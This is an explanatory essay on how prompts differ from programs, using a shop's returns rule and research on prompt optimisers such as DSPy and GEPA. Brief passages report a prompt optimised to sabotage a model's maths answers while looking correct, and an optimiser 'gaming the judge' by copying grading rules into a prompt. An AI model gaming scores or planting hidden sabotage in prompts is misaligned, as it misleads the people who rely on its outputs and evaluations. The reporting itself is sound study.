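# Prompting and programming: specification, elicitation and what language models can be led to do

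## How a program and a prompt each produce behaviour

A computer program is a written procedure for a machine to carry out. A prompt is text that someone gives to a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. People now use prompts for many jobs that once needed a program, such as sorting complaints or answering a shop's customers. A program's behaviour follows from its text and the rules of its language, whereas a model's response depends on both the prompt and the model's training, which the prompt's author usually had no part in.

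### From source code to behaviour

Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or C. Each language has a semantics, which defines the operation that each construct performs. In Python, `x = 3 + 4` means to compute the value on the right and store it under the name on the left. A compiler or interpreter is a program that turns source code into operations a processor can execute. If a Python interpreter runs this line and stores 8 under `x`, the error is in the interpreter rather than the code.

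Code is only one layer of a software system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists the layers as intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. In its example of a phone app, the intention is to stop nuisance calls. The specification, a statement of what the system must do, requires a blacklist of call-centre numbers, an update at a set interval of days, and a check of each incoming call against the list. The algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for meeting those requirements, and the source code is that procedure written in a particular language.

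That specification is in ordinary English, so plain language alone does not separate prompts from the materials of software engineering. What makes a text a specification is the use people put it to. In a phrase that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher of computing Raymond Turner, a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built. When program and specification disagree, programmers normally change the program. (Sometimes they find that the specification misstated what the client wanted, and change that.)

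A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. Testers can try only some of the inputs, which is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. But because the semantics fixes what each line does, a programmer can sometimes draw conclusions about every possible input from the program's text alone.

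### From a prompt to a response

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average at about 3.5 English characters per token. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. If token *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is

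pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting known as temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens are in the running to open a reply: "Yes" with score 2, "Sorry" with score 1 and "That" with score 0. At T = 1, "Yes" has a probability of 67%. At T = 0.5 it rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. Low temperatures favour the leading token and high ones spread the chances out. The formula breaks down at T = 0, where by convention the software simply takes the highest-scoring token.

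Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating the process until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the tokens before it. An early draw can greatly affect the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that starts with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal. Many current models use this same loop to generate first some reasoning and then the answer.

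The scores come from the network's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Pretraining makes the network better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, and the result is a base model. A base model continues documents, so if it is given a customer's question, it may well continue with three more customers' questions, since web pages often list such questions one after another.

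Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it, changing its weights by further training on chosen examples or rewards. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model. People wrote example answers for the network to imitate, then ranked its outputs. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its scores guided further training of the first. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. On a test of toxic language, though, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, so the improvement depended on both the training and the prompt.

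Few developers publish the whole process, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Building the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The team turned the base into a "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" variant, which answers directly. The same prompt can therefore get quite different responses from two models that share nearly all of their training. The stages also overlap, because the team deliberately put instruction data and reasoning examples into the later part of base training.

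A developer who builds a product on an assistant model usually doesn't change the model's weights, but writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's messages. It can be as short as this example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The network receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one token sequence, with markers between them. Post-training gives the system prompt its authority over the user's messages.

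The developer can also include a few worked examples of the task in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt contained examples, with no change to the weights. The examples affect only the responses to that prompt, whereas fine-tuning on them would have altered the model for every later prompt.

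### One returns rule, written twice

Take a shop that lets customers return goods within 30 days. As a Python function, the rule might look like this:

```python
def can_return(purchase_date, today):
    days = (today - purchase_date).days
    return days <= 30
```

As a system prompt for a customer-service assistant, it might look like this:

> You are the customer-service assistant for a homeware shop. Customers can return goods within 30 days. Answer politely and briefly.

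The function's author had to settle some questions that the prompt's author could skip. The 30 days run from purchase, not delivery, and the thirtieth day counts because the comparison is `<=` rather than `<`. The function also needs to receive today's date, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

If a customer bought a kettle 12 days ago, the function subtracts one date from the other, gets 12, compares it with 30 and returns `True`. Python's definition accounts for every step. The assistant will very probably reply that the customer can return the kettle, and may offer to start the process. The "30 days" in the prompt makes a yes likely, but only because training has produced a network in which a stated rule shifts the probabilities of the text that follows. The offer of help comes from post-training, as nothing in the prompt suggests it except the word "politely".

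Now suppose a customer writes that she wants to return a lamp her aunt gave her and has no receipt, a case nobody at the shop had considered. The function has no purchase date, and if other code passes it an empty value, Python stops with an error because the language doesn't define subtracting an empty value from a date. A program can also fail without an error. If a clerk mistypes the purchase date as one next month, the function computes a negative number of days, which is less than 30, and approves the return. In both cases the language's semantics determine the result, and a programmer could have predicted it by reading three lines of code.

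The assistant will produce a fluent reply rather than stop with an error. It might offer store credit, ask for the aunt's order number, or refuse. Real shops do all of these things, and the text a model trains on is full of their policies. All of these replies also fit the prompt, which is underspecified because it leaves out something that matters, and incompatible behaviours satisfy it equally well. If the reply offers store credit, the shop has made a promise that no one there decided to make.

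Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, put models in roughly this position. They built 400 scenarios around ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, gave four models the policy and a simulated customer, and sorted the results into seven outcomes, from full refund to denial. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. Part of that spread is chance, since a single model often disagreed with itself on a second run. Part of it comes from the policy, since human annotators who judged ten of the underlying tasks also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were defensible. The result is therefore evidence that a rule which looks complete can leave the outcome dependent on which model the shop uses, but only weak evidence that models read rules badly.

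Developers know this and write longer prompts. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service models, instructs the model to get explicit confirmation before it changes an order, to deny requests that go against the policy, and to transfer the customer to a human when a request falls outside what it can do. Given an instruction like the last one, the model might transfer the customer with the lamp to a member of staff. That depends on whether it treats a gift without a receipt as an ordinary return or as something outside its scope, because the instruction doesn't specify which it is.

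In the last case, the programmer mistypes `<` for `<=`. The program then refuses a customer who bought a kettle on 1 March and returns it on 31 March, exactly 30 days later. One test exposes the fault. The programmer finds the line, changes one character, and can be sure that the change affects only customers on day 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as tracing a fault to its layer. Here the fault is in the code, which doesn't meet the specification. The lamp was a different kind of failure because the specification itself didn't express what the shop wanted, so correcting the code alone would not fix it.

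When the assistant turns away the same customer, the developer has no faulty line to find. The model may have treated "within 30 days" as excluding the thirtieth. It may have lacked today's date and produced a wrong one. Something in the customer's wording may have made a refusal more likely, or the refusal may have been an unlikely output that would not recur in fifty attempts. The developer can add a sentence saying that day 30 counts and run the case many times to see whether the refusals stop. But the new sentence becomes part of the input to every future reply, including replies about lamps, so she has to recheck cases that used to work. The prompt is also both the standard by which she judges the reply wrong and one of the causes of that reply, two roles that software engineers keep separate.

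The function returns the same answer for the same two dates every time, but the assistant may not, because sampling is random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from an AI company, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at that setting. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This changes the rounding enough to alter an occasional token. With rewritten arithmetic routines, the model produced 1,000 identical texts, though more slowly. Variation between runs therefore comes from how companies serve models, and engineers can remove it. Developers do not always control the temperature, however, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave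 it out of their requests. Even if the assistant were perfectly repeatable, its prompt would still contain nothing about gifts.

### Prompts that ask for code and prompts that run

The shop's owner could also have asked a model to write `can_return` for her. That request is a prompt too, but it produces code, and the model plays no further part once she has checked and installed that code. Customers then deal with a program, which has the strengths and weaknesses of a program. By contrast, the model processes the system prompt afresh with every message.

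Lasting prompts like these are also built into software, where customers don't see them. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how such prompts change over time, gives an example from an open-source data tool. The prompt is a template with slots for a user's query and a list of search results, and it ends with an instruction to answer with only a link. Each time the software runs, it fills the slots and passes on the model's output. *PromptPex* (2025), which is about testing such prompts, distinguishes them from chatbot instructions because they often have well-defined inputs and outputs, as a function does. Many products combine prompts and programs. A sensible shop would have the assistant handle the conversation and call `can_return` to check the dates.

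The author of a prompt relies on a model she did not train, whether the prompt runs inside a product or opens a conversation. People describe prompting in three ways. The first is that a prompt is a program in natural language. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) defends this view for some prompts, drawing on interviews with 20 developers. The second is that a prompt draws out abilities and behaviours that training has already put into the model. The third is that prompting is skilled communication, closer to briefing a capable colleague who is new to the job than to writing code.

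## The view that a prompt is a program

Some prompts are more like programs than others. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "prompt program" for a prompt that accepts variable inputs and that a model carries out within software. One of their examples is a prompt in a video-meeting service that takes a transcript and a participant's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. The shop's system prompt also qualifies, because it handles whatever each customer writes. A one-time request for a chatbot to explain an error message isn't a prompt program, because nobody will run it again on other inputs.

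Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 45 minutes each, choosing people who differed in employer, model and application. The median developer had 8.5 years of programming experience and had written ten prompt programs. The researchers labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into categories, and kept interviewing for a while after interviews stopped adding anything new. They recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

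Much of what the developers described would be familiar to any programmer. They split large jobs into several prompts with one responsibility each, and tested each prompt alone and then the whole chain. Some kept old versions in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Other parts had no close equivalent in programming. One developer estimated that about 80% of the requirements came from watching what the model did. Another missed being able to pause a program and inspect it step by step, and several fixed faults by trying changes more or less at random. The developers also had to collect realistic inputs to test on, which the researchers regard as a new central activity. Two prompt changes that each worked well could produce something terrible when combined.

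Reiter (2026), in *Software engineering of prompts*, finds a counterpart for each stage of a software project in his own work with prompts. He researches systems that generate text, and he is writing about prompts for serious uses such as giving medical advice. Debugging seems much the same to him. He finds a case that fails, adds a rule, and sometimes discovers that the rule has caused new errors. Requirements differ more, because he can give the model a set of clinical guidelines or leave details out and hope that it fills them in correctly. Maintenance worries him most, because it accounts for most of the lifetime cost of successful software and he doubts that anyone knows how to maintain a prompt when the vendor can change or withdraw the underlying model. He adds that non-programmers see this differently, because they can now build things they once had to pay for, and a flawed system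 is often far better for them than none.

Prompts also mix what a system should do with how it should do it, which software engineers try to keep separate. In *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) introduce the Prompt Triangle, which sorts the contents of a prompt into requirements, general solutions (such as a choice of technology) and specific solutions (such as the exact form of a function). Of 359 opening prompts that developers sent to ChatGPT in 2023, 290 were about coding, and 247 of those contained all three. Only two stated a requirement and nothing else. Including all three kinds is easier than it sounds, since "in Python" counts as a general solution. These prompts were requests for code, but prompts that run inside a product also mix requirements and solutions. For the shop's assistant, "Answer politely" is a requirement and "call `can_return`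 to check the dates" is an instruction about method. When something goes wrong, a colleague who inherits the prompt can't always tell which sentences she can change.

### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra attacked the idea of programming in ordinary language decades before anyone could try it on this scale. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short essay from the late 1970s, he considers a proposal to build machines that people could instruct in their native languages. Supporters expected the machine to take over part of the human's work. Dijkstra replies that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because people and machines also have to communicate across the boundary between them, and a badly chosen boundary can add work on both sides.

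Dijkstra argues that a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that ordinary language lets through. In his view, the naturalness people see in their own language is mostly the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He says mathematics stalled for as long as mathematicians argued in words and pictures, and that symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

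The returns rule shows what Dijkstra means. If the programmer misspells `purchase_date` inside the function, Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. If the system prompt allows returns within 30 days but, forty lines later, makes all sales of lighting final, no error appears, and the customer with the lamp gets a reply in good English whichever rule the model follows. Formal notation doesn't catch every mistake. Python accepts `<` typed in place of `<=`, and Dijkstra himself calls the computer an automaton that will faithfully carry out nonsensical instructions. He claims only that symbols rule out a large class of errors before anyone has to notice them.

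In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts that ordinary language is ambiguous but argues that people can still program in it. He points out that almost every program began as a request in ordinary language. Programmers handle the ambiguity with common sense and questions, such as whether a customer who wants a "daily average" means the mean or the median. He describes specification as a loop in which each exchange removes some ambiguity, and thinks critics wrongly picture a single step from a vague request to a perfect program. He expects people to go back to formal notation where exact answers matter.

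This answer works well for prompts that ask for code, since someone can correct the program before a customer sees it. It works less well for prompts that are themselves run as programs. When the customer with the lamp writes in, the shop's owner isn't there to explain the prompt, so the model has to decide what she meant. The owner can read the transcripts later and revise the prompt, but she may lose a customer each time she finds a mistake this way.

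Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, questions whether ambiguity is a defect. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), he holds that well-written ordinary language is now good enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks people care about, and asks whether clarity should replace symbolic notation as the standard. In a second post, *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he compares prompting to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and a solver finds a solution that meets them. On this view, the ambiguity that critics object to is often useful generality, and much of the skill lies in specifying less.

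"Answer politely and briefly" fits this description well, because thousands of replies would satisfy it and the shop doesn't mind which one the customer gets. The rule about 30 days fits it badly, because it allows either store credit or a refusal for the lamp, and the shop cares a great deal which one the customer gets. Leaving something open is harmless only if every permitted outcome is acceptable, and the author can't know that without having thought of the outcomes. Language models also lack a constraint solver's guarantee that the answer will meet the stated conditions.

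### Programming by experiment

Another reply to Dijkstra is that programmers gave up the kind of understanding he valued long before they had language models. Gerald Sussman, who taught MIT's famous introductory programming course for many years, explained in these terms why the university had dropped it. Emerick (2009), in *Why MIT now uses python instead of scheme*, paraphrases his remarks from memory. Programmers used to think for a long time and assemble small pieces that they fully understood. By the 1990s the pieces had become so large and numerous that nobody could know them all, and programming had turned into "doing science" on the parts. Katz (2016), in *Programming by poking*, reports a later talk in which Sussman gave the method in a sentence: "You grab this piece of library and you poke at it." (A library is a body of ready-made code.)

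If that is programming, a developer who tries a prompt, looks at the output and adjusts the wording is doing nothing new. Nam (2026), in *Programming by prompting, prompting by poking*, draws this connection for AI coding assistants, but in the end he agrees with Dijkstra and advises that people still have to reason formally about the code they accept. Sussman also defended the older principles, answering with an emphatic no when Emerick asked him whether experiment had made them obsolete.

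The comparison is fair, but a library is much easier to experiment on. A determined programmer can often read its source code. A developer can also keep using the same version for years, so a test showing that a function rejects an empty list reveals a rule that will still hold next year. Testing a prompt shows at best how often it produces a given result, and it is hard to say which other inputs that result covers. One developer quoted by Liang and colleagues described being pleased with a prompt, then trying it on a different set of inputs and finding it "just terrible".

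Experiments are most useful when they build an understanding that predicts the next case. Programmers call this a mental model, and experts in most fields have better ones than beginners. But in Liang and colleagues' interviews with 20 developers, doubt about how the model would behave was about as common among the experienced as among the rest, which is awkward for the view that prompting is programming. Eleven developers said they weren't always confident in their understanding of the model's behaviour. They included four of the seven who had written 20 or more prompt programs, and seven of the twelve who had written fewer. (One developer gave no number.) One developer who had written ten prompts had never felt able to predict a model's behaviour and didn't expect that he ever would.

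The evidence is limited because the groups are tiny and the interviewers recorded how confident people felt, not how often their predictions came true. An experienced prompter may simply be more aware of what can go wrong. The developers were also using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, while ordinary language stays ambiguous. Still, if prompting had learnable rules like a programming language, someone who had written 35 prompts ought to feel surer than someone who had written three, and the interviews show no sign of that.

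### Letting software write the prompt

One response is to stop relying on anyone's intuition about wording. DSPy, an open-source framework, is the most developed form of the view that prompts are programs, and its users need not write the final prompt at all. They declare what goes in and what comes out, supply examples and a measure of success, and leave the wording to a prompt optimiser, which is software that searches for a prompt scoring well on that measure. For the shop, the declaration and the measure might look roughly like this:

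```python
class DecideReturn(dspy.Signature):
    """Decide how the shop should handle a return request."""
    message = dspy.InputField()
    decision = dspy.OutputField(desc="accept, refuse or refer to staff")

def success(example, prediction, trace=None):
    return prediction.decision == example.decision
```

DSPy calls the first part a signature and turns it into a plain first prompt, with the sentence in quotation marks as the instruction. The second part compares the model's decision with the one the shop's owner marked as correct for that example. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains that DSPy treats the text of the prompt as something to learn, much as training treats a network's weights. One of its optimisers, MIPROv2, rewrites the instructions and chooses worked examples at the same time, using a statistical model of past scores to estimate which combinations are worth trying.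 Another, GEPA, uses a language model to read the failures and work out what went wrong.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the goal as an equation. Let x be an input, m whatever is needed to grade the answer (here the owner's decision), Φ(x; p) the system's output when its prompt is p, and μ a score between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for

p* = arg maxₚ E[ μ(Φ(x; p), m) ]

which is the prompt with the highest average score over the inputs the system will meet. It may run the system only a limited number of times, so in practice it settles for a good prompt rather than the best one.

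Here is an invented example of one round of GEPA on the shop's problem. GEPA draws three examples from the training set: a kettle bought 12 days ago, a toaster on its thirtieth day, and the lamp without a receipt. The owner has marked them "accept", "accept" and "refer to staff". With the current prompt, the model answers "accept", "refuse" and "accept", so it scores one out of three. For each failure, the measure can also return a comment, such as that staff have to decide any case without proof of purchase. GEPA gives a second model the prompt, the three responses, the scores and the comments, and asks for a better prompt. The new prompt adds that day 30 falls within the return period and that cases without a receipt go to staff. GEPA tests it on the same three examples. The model now gets all three right, so GEPA adds the new prompt to a pool of candidates and scores it on a separate validation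 set. GEPA repeats these rounds until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Simpler optimisers always revise the prompt that currently scores best, so they can get stuck refining one idea. GEPA records which prompts do best on each validation example and discards any that another prompt beats on some examples and matches on the rest. It then picks one of the remaining prompts to revise, favouring those that do best on many examples. A prompt that is mediocre on average but unusually good with gifts can therefore survive and contribute to later prompts. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 when they always revised the top-scoring prompt.

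Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, call tools of this kind prompt compilers. The name is apt in that DSPy programmers no longer write prompts by hand, just as C programmers no longer write machine code by hand. When the vendor replaces the model, a DSPy programmer can run the optimiser again on the same declaration, much as a C programmer recompiles the same source for a new processor. This partly answers Reiter's worry about maintenance, provided that the examples are still good.

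But a compiler translates a text that already has an exact meaning, and a correct compiler preserves that meaning for every input. "Decide how the shop should handle a return request" has no exact meaning to preserve. The owner's decisions on the examples contain nearly everything that matters about the shop's policy, and the optimiser tries to find wording that reproduces them. This is closer to training a statistical model than to compiling. It calls for the same precautions, such as keeping a test set that the optimiser never sees, and carries the same risk of fitting the examples and failing elsewhere. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt that is superior on one benchmark often loses that advantage on another.

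### What optimisers achieve

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition mathematics, following instructions, and answering questions that require several searches. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 raised it to 47.8. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights by rewarding good outputs, raised it to 48.9 after 24,000 runs per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning beat GEPA only on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, scoring 38% against 32% on only 30 problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

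Part of the gain came from starting with prompts that contained very little. In one task, a system searches for documents, reads a summary of what it has found and then searches again for what is missing. The starting prompt for the second search only named its inputs and its output. GEPA's version is about a page long and includes advice that a good human instructor might give. For example, if the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

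Later results are more mixed. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six optimisers on eight models, starting each from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle. Most models improved with at least one optimiser, but no optimiser was best for all of them, and some made certain models worse. None of the six helped GPT-5.6 Luna, although it initially solved only 32% of the puzzles.

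Yang and Li got similar results with strong reasoning models. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed the score of qwen3.8-flash by 0.002, less than the variation between repeated runs on the same day. Their own rule-guided optimiser made the score worse in several runs, from 0.67 to about 0.13. On a set of hard science questions, GEPA went through 28 rounds without finding a revision worth keeping. They conclude that optimisers can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions but can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. However, their searches were mostly very small, with five examples to learn from and 20 to test on, whereas GEPA's original experiments used thousands of runs. The study therefore doesn't rule out gains from a longer search, but it gives developers good reason to compare any optimised prompt with the original before using it.

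### A score in place of a specification

DSPy uses a measure of success in place of the specification that ordinary software would have. This can work for some jobs, such as sorting complaints into five categories, where each output is a single label that a person can judge right or wrong. If nothing else about the output matters, a high score on a large, realistic sample provides most of what anyone could want from a specification.

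Scoring a prompt's results may even be a better guide to its quality than reading it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at the AIME while still describing the task and the answer format correctly. The resulting prompt included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended its replies with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of the answer. Someone who checked the prompt against the task would have found a few odd sentences but nothing missing, and would have had to run it to discover the fault.

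However, a requirement such as "no refund without proof of purchase" applies to every case, while GEPA's equation rewards a high average score. If one customer in twenty is returning a gift, a prompt that gets every gift wrong and everything else right scores 95%, and so does a prompt that makes the same number of errors at random. The shop's owner would want to know which prompt she had. She could count gifts separately or give them more weight, but only if she had already identified gifts as a problem, which she failed to do when she wrote the original prompt.

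Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested what happens to requirements that the score leaves out. Their starting prompt asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. It also told the model to output only a single JSON object (a standard data format), cite its sources, keep answers to 20 words, and reply "UNANSWERABLE" where the text gave no answer. The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt to raise a score that counted only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but the rate of valid citations fell by 11 to 42 percentage points.

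Han and Kim traced these failures to their 200-token cap on responses, although they looked like the result of optimising the score at the expense of everything it didn't measure. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, so between 14% and 47% of responses were cut off before giving any answer or citations. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, no responses were cut off, accuracy rose further, to between 55% and 64%, and the model followed the rules on citations, length and unanswerable questions about as well as before.

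The one rule the model still broke under the optimised prompts was to output only the JSON object. Between 26% and 62% of responses now opened with reasoning, compared with 3% under the starting prompt, although the optimised prompts almost always kept the key phrase of the instruction. Under the starting prompt, 90% of outputs also broke the rule, but usually by wrapping the object in formatting marks, which software can easily strip off. The score didn't reflect the change because Han and Kim's grading software extracted the object from any surrounding text. A company whose software expected bare JSON would have installed a more accurate prompt and seen its system fail. These results cover one model and mainly one task, so they don't show how often optimisers do this, but they do show that unscored requirements can survive an optimiser and that anyone relying on them has to check each one.

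Yang and Li found the opposite problem, an optimiser that learned the measure too well. GEPA improved gpt-6's score on the financial analysis task, but the new prompt contained rules from the grading scheme, including a warning that "violations score zero". GEPA had inferred these rules from the comments on failed attempts. Yang and Li put the total gain at 0.14 and attribute about a quarter of it to these rules, although the two scores they print, 0.70 and 0.89, differ by 0.19. They call this gaming the judge. The term fits only because the grading scheme didn't capture everything that a user of the analysis wanted. If it had, writing its rules into the prompt would have been the optimiser's proper job.

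Many developers have only an approximate measure of what they want. The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed found it hard to "quantify the concept of good", and mostly judged outputs by reading them. Some used a second model to grade outputs, and one estimated that about one in ten failed tests was a grading error. Others couldn't decide which label was correct for an example. A developer can add a missing requirement to the measure, and some optimisers can take several requirements into account. But she first has to notice that the requirement is missing, and then find a way for software to check it. Writing a check for "don't promise the customer anything we haven't agreed to" may be harder than writing the prompt.

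## The view that a prompt draws out what training put there

If a prompt only brings out behaviour that training has already made possible, a better prompt can't supply missing knowledge, as Yang and Li concluded. On this view, training leaves a model able to do a huge number of things, from translating French to imitating a press release, and the prompt determines which of them it does next. This would explain how the shop's assistant could answer the customer with the lamp even though its prompt didn't mention gifts. If so, people who write prompts are less like programmers than like biologists who put an animal in different situations and record how it behaves.

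### From "TL;DR" to task location

OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-2, released in 2019, solely to predict text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they explain that they wanted an alternative to building a new dataset for every task, which would be very hard to keep scaling up. GPT-2 turned out to summarise an article if someone added "TL;DR" after it. The letters stand for "too long; didn't read", and people online write them just before a summary, so a summary was the most likely continuation. In their 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan credit experiments like this with popularising the use of prompts to discover what models can do.

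A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. The model's scores rose with the number of examples, and its score with no examples was often less than half its score with many. The paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, implies that the model learns the task from the examples as it processes them.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) disagreed, arguing in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the main function of the examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". Translation is their clearest case. A few pairs of sentences can't teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from training, and the examples can do little more than indicate that the task is translation. If so, a prompt that clearly indicates the task should work without examples.

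They tried this on a version of GPT-3 with about 13 billion parameters and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. One prompt followed OpenAI's format. The other was just the word "French", a colon and the French sentence, then "English" and a colon.

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

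With the colon format, ten examples improved the translations very little, and a single example made them worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the single example as part of a continuing story. When OpenAI's format failed without examples, the model had often written another French sentence instead of a translation, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in.

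This evidence comes from a single task, and it is mixed. On a smaller model, the colon prompt without examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format reached with ten examples. OpenAI had also published a score of 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test, and none of their prompts matched its score. Still, the results show that a low score without examples can mean that the model never started on the task.

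### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose a mechanism for task location. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to pick up what kind of document it is. Short biographies often give a nationality after a name. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has picked up this pattern will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues speak of hidden "concepts" and write the formula as an integral, but with a list of separate tasks it becomes a sum:

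p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The first factor is how likely the output is if the text is an instance of a given task, and the second is how likely that task is given the prompt so far. By Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies the odds on a task by how many times more likely the example is under that task than under the alternatives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that the task is translation starts at 0.1, and that the only alternative is a French text that continues. The odds on translation are then 1 to 9. Each translated pair is 8 times as likely if the task is translation, so the odds rise to 8 to 9 after one pair, 64 to 9 after two, and 512 to 9 after three. Suppose also that the model gives a correct English sentence 90% of the time when the task is translation, and 5% of the time otherwise.

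| Examples in the prompt | Probability that the task is translation | Probability of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The model's skill at translation stayed at 90% throughout and only the probability of the task changed, although the last column looks like the record of a model learning French. No number of examples could raise the result above 90%, and a task with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero.

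Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. One assumption is that the training data included the task. Another is that each example carries enough evidence about the task to outweigh the confusion caused by the abrupt jumps in few-shot prompts, such as from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's, which are rare in real documents. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text from five made-up concepts. The networks improved with more examples of those concepts and failed on concepts that were absent from training. But five concepts are very few, and a model trained on trillions of tokens might assemble a new task from parts of old ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion using different mathematics in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They showed that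 if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, learning from examples is more about identifying the task than learning it.

Real models follow the pattern quite closely in at least some settings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave chat models up to 128 examples of a persona's answers to yes-or-no questions. The probability of answering in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted the probabilities on data it hadn't been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. The one change it needed from the arithmetic above was to give later examples less weight than earlier ones. There is also evidence from inside the models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that restoring a model's internal representation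 of a task lets it do the task with no instructions or examples in the prompt.

### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples mainly identify a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They used six models, each with two inference methods, and put 16 examples in the prompt. They compared correctly labelled examples, such as an enthusiastic film review marked "positive", with examples whose labels were drawn at random, so that the same review might be marked "negative". Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Models usually did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples.

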